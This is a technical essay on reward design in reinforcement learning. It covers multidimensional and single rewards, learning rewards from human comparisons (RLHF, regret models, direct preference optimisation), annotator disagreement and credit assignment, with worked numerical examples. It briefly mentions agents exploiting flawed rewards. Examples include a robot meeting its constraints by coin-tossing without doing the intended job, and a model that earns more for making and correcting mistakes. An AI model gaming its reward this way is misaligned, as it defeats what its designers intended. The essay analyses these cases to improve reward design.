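Designers can express strictly more with multidimensional Markov rewards than with single ones. Bowling and colleagues credit Miura with proving this, but note that multidimensional rewards violate at least one of their own axioms. Extra dimensions also don't supply missing structure. Miura's two minimums for the two-room robot kept its return for polishing between 2 and 8. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to always mop or always polish has an expected return of 5 for polishing, so it meets both minimums without ever doing what the designer wanted.

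Incomparability also matters when a system learns its rewards from people who compare trajectories. Developers commonly discard the pairs that a person can't decide between. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that these pairs are informative because they show where goals conflict. In their model, a person can prefer either trajectory, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. The person is more likely to call them incomparable when the differences between the trajectories vary more from one goal to another.

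Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 4 on one goal and worse by 4 on a second. Under one choice of model settings, the person calls the pair incomparable about 99% of the time. If the trajectory is instead better by 4 on both goals, the person prefers it about 95% of the time. The added detail makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the basic properties they require leads to a convex fitting problem, so an algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. They also assume that the designer knows how many goals there are.

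### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. This claim concerns what an agent can learn by maximising a reward, while the reward hypothesis of Sutton, a co-author, concerns which goals a reward can express. In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

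In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) agree that maximising reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise.

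This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to single numbers. If someone values each trajectory by the lower of its two totals, the compromise is worth 4 and the others are worth 0. Step rewards can add up to this single number, given enough memory. Skalse and Abate's theorem about tasks with several goals doesn't rule this out, since it covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action.

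Absolute priorities are a more serious problem for a single number. Suppose safety always comes before speed. Large enough weights can represent this priority when there are finitely many outcomes and no uncertainty, but no weight is large enough when the agent faces gambles. For example, if an accident has a reward of -1,000,000 and arriving early has a reward of 1, the agent will accept a one in two million chance of an accident to arrive early.

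In 1953, Melvin Hausner showed that a list of numbers compared in order can represent such priorities if we give up continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends his theorem to sequences of events and derives a recursive equation for their value in a simple case with two numbers. Such a ranking still satisfies independence, unlike a minimum on expected safety. It needs more than one number, but those numbers can accumulate much as ordinary rewards do.

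The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat methods for several goals as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. Vamplew and colleagues are right about the form of the reward, but an agent with a list still needs a way to choose. If its choices satisfy the four axioms, one number per trajectory can represent them, however many rewards the agent receives.

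Separate rewards have practical advantages even then. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car with one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and retrain the car. An agent that receives the four rewards separately can learn policies for different weightings in advance and switch as soon as the price changes. Vamplew and colleagues also think several rewards are usually easier to specify than one, but they accept that these practical advantages don't refute a theoretical hypothesis.

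The biological evidence from Vamplew and colleagues is less convincing. They argue that even if the brain compares hunger, thirst and pain on a common scale, their relative weights change with circumstances, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can also be higher for food when the animal is hungry, as long as hunger is part of the state. Vamplew and colleagues add that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so no single signal could combine the two. Pitis's result supports the weaker conclusion that a single reward can combine goals with different time preferences, but may need extra memory to do so.

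Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern, comparing the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that an agent with separate rewards could explain which trade-offs it made and ask for help with unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent running an automated factory may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If a parrot got loose there, the agent could shut down safely or call a human. These are good reasons to keep rewards separate, even when one number could represent the goal. But they depend on the designer having thought of the right rewards, because an agent with no reward for animal safety would not detect the conflict.

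## How do learning systems use judgments of whole trajectories?

A designer who can't write down a reward may still recognise good behaviour. Many learning systems therefore start from judgments of what an agent has done, such as a choice between two trajectories or a score for a finished text. A judge can consider the order and structure of the whole trajectory, but whether the agent learns to do so depends on how the system turns the judgments into rewards.

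### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the tasks' own rewards. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback.

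To learn from choices, the network needs an assumption about how step rewards produce them. Christiano and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the undiscounted sums of the predicted rewards in each clip. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is about 88%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

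This formula assumes that a clip's value is a sum over its steps. Suppose annotators compare complete histories in the two-craft example, where staying is worth 10 and switching 4, and they always prefer staying. Let a and b be the rewards for a year at A and a year at B. AA and AB differ only in the second year, so the formula gives

P(AA ≻ AB) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)) and P(BB ≻ BA) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − b)).

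These two probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives the first choice a probability of 90%, it gives the second only 10%, although annotators make both choices every time. If the data contain equally many wins for AA and BB, the best fit is a = b, which predicts 50% for every comparison. Neither more data nor separate rewards for the two years would fix this.

The failure is harder to notice when the data are unbalanced. Suppose AA wins 60% of the comparisons and BB wins the other 40%, only because the annotators happened to see more pairs containing AA. The best fit then sets a about 0.41 higher than b. An agent that maximises this reward chooses AA, so the reward appears to work. But it ranks BB last, and it would make an agent that had already spent a year at B switch to A.

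The model can fit the annotators' choices if the reward may also depend on the previous year's craft. Christiano and colleagues used a short memory of this kind in the Atari games, where the reward depended on the last four observations. If each year were one observation, a memory of that length would be enough to fit these choices, but not a preference for finishing a five-year history in the craft one started with. Christiano and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could base the reward on the whole sequence.

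### Judging by regret

A clip usually shows only part of a trajectory, and people judging it may care about what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet touched the wall, so its rewards add up to 0. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which gives it a negative reward. The first clip has the higher total, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

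Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment, or part of a trajectory, by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing happens by chance,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the best return obtainable from a state. Suppose every step costs 1 until a robot reaches its goal, which is five steps away. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the opposite direction leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The sum of rewards is −2 in both cases. Putting regret into the preference formula, with lower regret counting as better, gives a 98% chance of preferring the steps towards the goal, compared with 50% for the summed rewards.

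When outcomes depend on chance, regret depends on the quality of decisions, not on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues had people compare short drives by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. They first taught the participants the task's rewards as amounts of money. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On choices the models had not been fitted to, the prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed rewards, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret therefore predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them very well.

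They also learned reward functions from these preferences. The regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often with small samples, and both models always did with large ones. However, the summed-reward model needed a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve it. Without that batch, its policy was worse than acting at random.

Part of the difficulty is that choices between equally long segments cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, as with the two-year histories earlier. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Regret changes when the best behaviour changes, so a regret model can distinguish the two reward functions.

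For the two crafts, however, the model still predicts 50% when it uses regret. All four histories start at the same point and end when there is nothing left to earn, so V*(start) is the same for all of them and V*(end) is 0. The difference in regret is therefore the difference in summed rewards. Regret better describes how people judge fragments, but it still assumes an underlying reward for each step.

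A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), points out that if people judge by regret but a program assumes that they add up rewards, the program learns each action's optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. An action's optimal advantage is its expected return minus that of the best action. This does no harm if the estimates are exact, because the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one, so only the best behaviour avoids a loss. But small errors can make the estimates around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, and the agent may then go round it forever instead of finishing.

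Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer rather than the formula used to model their answers. They showed participants the summed rewards or the regret of each segment, trained them to judge by one of these, or changed only the wording of the question. Both showing participants the values and training them brought their choices close to the intended model. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the models, perhaps because the procedure tired them.

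These results make it harder to treat a comparison as a direct measurement of how much someone values a trajectory. A person with the same rewards in mind can give different answers under different instructions. If annotators learn to add up step rewards, their choices will fit a sum, so the fit is not evidence that they value trajectories that way.

Comparing complete trajectories avoids the question of what happens after a clip ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such comparisons because models of how people judge segments may be wrong. Its method learns a correction to a designer's flawed reward. On a set of tasks where agents exploit flawed rewards, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the correction still depends only on the latest transition, so it would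 fail in the craft example as before. The experiments could not reveal this weakness, because a program generated the preferences from summed rewards. With human judges, comparisons of long trajectories also depend on memory, and people may neglect duration as they do with episodes of pain.

### Comparisons from an automaton

If a task has a known structure, a program can make the comparisons. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton, like the reward machines described earlier but without rewards, to track which parts of a task the agent has completed in the right order. In one grid world, the agent must fetch a key, open a chest to get a sword, collect a shield and then fight a dragon.

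The program ranks trajectories mainly by the number of subgoals completed in order, and then by the distance to the next one. Suppose each completed subgoal adds 100 points and each square of distance subtracts 1. An agent that has the key and is three squares from the chest scores 97, while an agent next to the chest but five squares from the key, which it hasn't fetched, scores −5. A neural network then learns step rewards that give the better trajectory a higher total by at least a fixed margin.

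The learned reward can depend on history because its input includes the automaton's current state as well as the agent's position and action. Reaching the chest can therefore earn more reward with the key than without it. Standard learning algorithms then work, as they do with a reward machine.

Alinejad and colleagues tested two versions of their method in six environments. One learned the reward once, and the other kept updating it as the agent improved. They compared both versions with a hand-written reward, a reward machine that gave a reward of 1 for each correct step through the task, and two other methods based on automata or logic. In reward earned per training step, the updating version did best in two of the four grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In a simulated warehouse and a task with a vehicle in hilly terrain, both versions outperformed all the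 other methods.

This is weaker evidence for learning from comparisons than it seems. The comparisons included the distance to the next subgoal, which gave the agent feedback even when it completed no subgoals. The reward machine gave rewards only for completed subgoals, apart from a small penalty per step. The experiments don't rule out that a reward machine with an extra reward for getting closer to the next subgoal would have done as well.

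Alinejad and colleagues also prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but they assume the learned totals are close to the true trajectory values. A ranking alone cannot guarantee this when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. If losing is worth −10 and winning is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If winning is worth only 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and is worse. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, so no number of error-free comparisons between them can show which action is best.

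Because people are inconsistent, their choices can show how much better one clip is than another. If the formula used by Christiano and colleagues is right, people choose a slightly better clip a little more than half the time and a much better one almost always, so how often they choose each clip indicates the size of the difference. A program that always gives the same answer for the same pair provides only a ranking of the clips.

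### Scoring a complete response

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat each token as an action, the state contains the prompt and everything written so far, so it already includes the history that a designer would have to add to a robot's state.

A score for the complete response is therefore a valid Markov reward at the last token, whatever it measures. Suppose a prompt asks for a story whose last sentence repeats its first, and the designer scores the story 10 if it does this and 0 otherwise. The two sentences may be a thousand tokens apart, but the final state and action contain both. If all earlier tokens earn 0 and there is no discounting, the return equals the score.

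Alternatively, we can treat the whole response as a single action, so there is only one reward and no sum. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model training this way, with annotators comparing two complete responses to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most human-feedback training of language models uses such single-step comparisons, which largely removes the difference between judging by summed rewards and judging by regret.

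Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward function. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, compares the model being trained with a fixed copy of the original. Suppose the new model is three times as likely as the original to produce the preferred response and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The difference in log-probability is log 3 − log 0.5 = log 6, which gives a predicted 86% chance that the annotator would make this choice when the method's scaling parameter is 1. Training increases this predicted chance.

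This calculation still includes a sum, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. But each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the sum can represent a preference about the response's structure.

Khorasani and colleagues extend the idea to agents in general, whose policies may depend on much less. Their method increases the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one. In the craft example, making AA more probable than AB requires a policy that is more likely to choose A than B in the second year, while making BB more probable than BA requires the opposite. A policy that doesn't depend on the first year's craft cannot do both, so learning without a reward function doesn't remove the need for memory.

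### When the text is not the whole state

Language models can process only a limited amount of text, and a long task may exceed the limit. If the program drops the beginning of the story, the first sentence is no longer part of the state. The same remaining text and the same last sentence can then earn a reward of 10 or 0, depending on the dropped sentence. A scorer with the full text can still give the right reward, but the model can't learn which sentence to repeat in each case. A stored summary fixes the problem only if it includes the first sentence.

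A transcript may also not show what happened outside the conversation. Suppose a language model books a flight with an online tool and earns 10 if the booking succeeds. The tool reports "done" every time, but 10% of its bookings fail. The transcript is the same whether or not the booking succeeds, so a reward of 9 is correct on average. If an update to the tool raises the failure rate to 50% without changing the message, the expected score for the same transcript falls to 5. A reward learned from old transcripts would still be 9, and the model would have no reason to check the booking.

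Other goals extend over many conversations. Suppose a tutor program teaches a student in two sessions and can use method A or B in each. Using one method throughout is worth 10 and changing methods is worth 4. If each session is a separate trajectory, the state in the second session doesn't include the first, so separate scores for each session can't depend on whether the method changed. This is the same problem as with the two crafts. The designer could instead treat the whole course as one trajectory, record the method used, and give the score at the end. But the program would then have to learn its choices in both sessions from that one score.

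### When annotators disagree

Even a score that can depend on every word of a response may not fit the judgments. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study training data that combine the preferences of many people. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | Y | Z |
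| Annotator 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Annotator 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose two thirds of raters prefer response X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To predict each of these preferences, the reward model has to score the preferred response higher by log 2, or about 0.69. No scores can do this for all three pairs, because the differences from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X must add up to 0, and here they would add up to about 2.08. The model fits the preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for each pair.

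This failure occurs because the annotators' combined preferences violate transitivity, even though each annotator is consistent. More memory wouldn't help, since the score already depends on the whole response.

A reward model usually turns each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates a score from it. Dong and colleagues divide the model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. The first arises because the representation treats different responses as the same. The second arises because no single score fits the combined preferences, even between responses the representation can distinguish. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it captures more of the disagreement.

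The tests used synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, with two existing text encoders. As the representations became more detailed, the first part of the error fell and the second rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A rise in the total must have a cause outside the theory, such as limits on the reward model or too little data. If the score can be any function of the representation, a reward model can ignore extra detail, so adding detail can't worsen its best possible error. In the example, a representation that doesn't distinguish X from Z also leads to a prediction of 50% for every pair. Adding the missing detail moves the error from the first part to the second but leaves the total unchanged. The division does show that a better text encoder can't remove all of the error.

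### Assigning credit for a final score

A single score for a long trajectory doesn't show which actions contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A simple approach makes every action in the trajectory more likely if the score was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

Suppose a model writes stories with a plain or an ornate opening and a plain or an ornate ending, choosing each with equal probability. The score depends only on the opening, with 10 for a plain one and 0 for an ornate one, so the expected score is 5. A plain ending follows a plain opening half the time, when the score is 5 above average, and an ornate opening the other half, when it is 5 below. These effects cancel over many stories, and the model learns that the ending doesn't affect the score. After a single story, however, it changes the probability of the ending as much as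 that of the opening. With hundreds of choices instead of two, it may need a great many samples to learn which ones affect the score.

When people judge shorter pieces of a trajectory, the credit is divided among fewer steps. Khorasani and colleagues also let annotators compare two actions in a single state, so the agent learns exactly which action to change. But the annotator then has to foresee where each action leads. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare short clips nearly as fast as they could compare single states, and that each comparison of clips was much more useful. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those researchers, using less than ten times as much human time. However, no one then judges any structure longer than a clip.

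A designer can also keep the final score and spread it over the steps. This preserves the ranking of policies if the step rewards in every complete trajectory add up to

c × final score + d,

where c is positive and both numbers are the same for all trajectories. Each policy's expected return then changes in the same way, so none can overtake another. If the available policies can produce every gamble between trajectories, no other redistribution works, because a ranking of gambles fixes the values up to their zero and unit.

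One way to meet the condition is to reward each step with the change in the predicted score, as in the telescoping construction. Suppose a model is writing a proof that will earn 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The predicted chance of success starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7 after a good idea and falls to 0.2 after a mistake, but the model corrects the mistake and the proof succeeds. The rewards are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 0.6. If the proof had failed, they would have added up to −0.4. Every total is 0.4 below the final score, so the totals rank trajectories the same way the final scores do, even if the predictions along the way are poor. This holds as long as the starting prediction doesn't depend on the policy, the last value is the true score, and there is no discounting.

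Small changes to the rewards can break the condition. If the designer replaces negative rewards with 0 to avoid discouraging the model, the proof with the mistake gets 1.1, while one that goes straight to the answer gets 0.6. The model then gets more reward for making mistakes and correcting them than for avoiding them.

Using averages to divide the score among steps can also destroy the ranking of trajectories. In the craft example, a first year at A leads to 10 if the person stays and 4 if they switch, for an average of 7. Every other year at either craft has the same average. If each year receives half of its average, every year earns 3.5 and all four trajectories total 7, because averaging has removed the part of the score that depended on whether the person stayed or switched.

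### Rewarding outcomes or steps

Designers often judge the intermediate steps separately instead of spreading a final score across them. This can give the agent more information, but it may change the goal. Suppose a language model earns 1 for each correct line of a mathematical solution. A correct five-line solution earns 5, while one with nine correct lines and a wrong answer earns 9. Rewarding only the answer avoids this problem, but it gives full marks to a solution in which two errors cancel.

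In *MoRe-ERL*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward on robot arms that had to reach a target without hitting moving obstacles. Their method starts with a planned motion and changes part of it. In a single decision, the policy chooses when the change begins and ends and what smooth curve the arm follows in between. The algorithm assigns the return to that whole decision, so it doesn't have to work out which moment of the motion produced it.

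With step rewards, the robot arm received a score at every moment for collisions and for its distance from the target. With outcome rewards, it received these scores only at the end, but it also received a small penalty during the motion for exceeding its joint limits. The outcome reward depends on history because the arm may have hit something on its way to the target.

Huang and colleagues tuned the step rewards to suit conventional algorithms, which choose an action at every moment. Their method still performed about as well as those algorithms with step rewards, and it did better with outcome rewards. In the harder task, where one arm had to avoid another, the conventional algorithms failed to learn a reasonable policy with either kind of reward.

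The table gives the share of trials in which the arm reached its target without a collision.

| Method | Avoiding moving boxes | Avoiding another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing part of a planned motion (MoRe-ERL) | 88.9% | 76.7% |
| Changing the whole planned motion | 88.1% | 67.4% |
| Learning a whole motion from nothing | 73.1% | 13.3% |
| Conventional planner with 1 second (boxes) or 5 seconds (arm) to plan | 92.8% | 39.2% |

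The learned policies took about a hundredth of a second to produce a motion. The conventional planner solved 86% of the two-arm problems when given two minutes to plan, so the time limit partly explains its low score in the table.

The comparison between rewards doesn't isolate the effect of giving the reward only at the end, because the two rewards represent different goals. Adding up distances at every moment favours an arm that gets close to its target early, while the outcome reward depends only on where the arm finishes. A cleaner test would spread the same final score over the steps while preserving every trajectory's total. Scoring whole motions also can't explain most of the success with two arms, because the method that learned from scratch scored whole motions too and succeeded in only 13.3% of trials. Much of the improvement came from starting with a planned motion.
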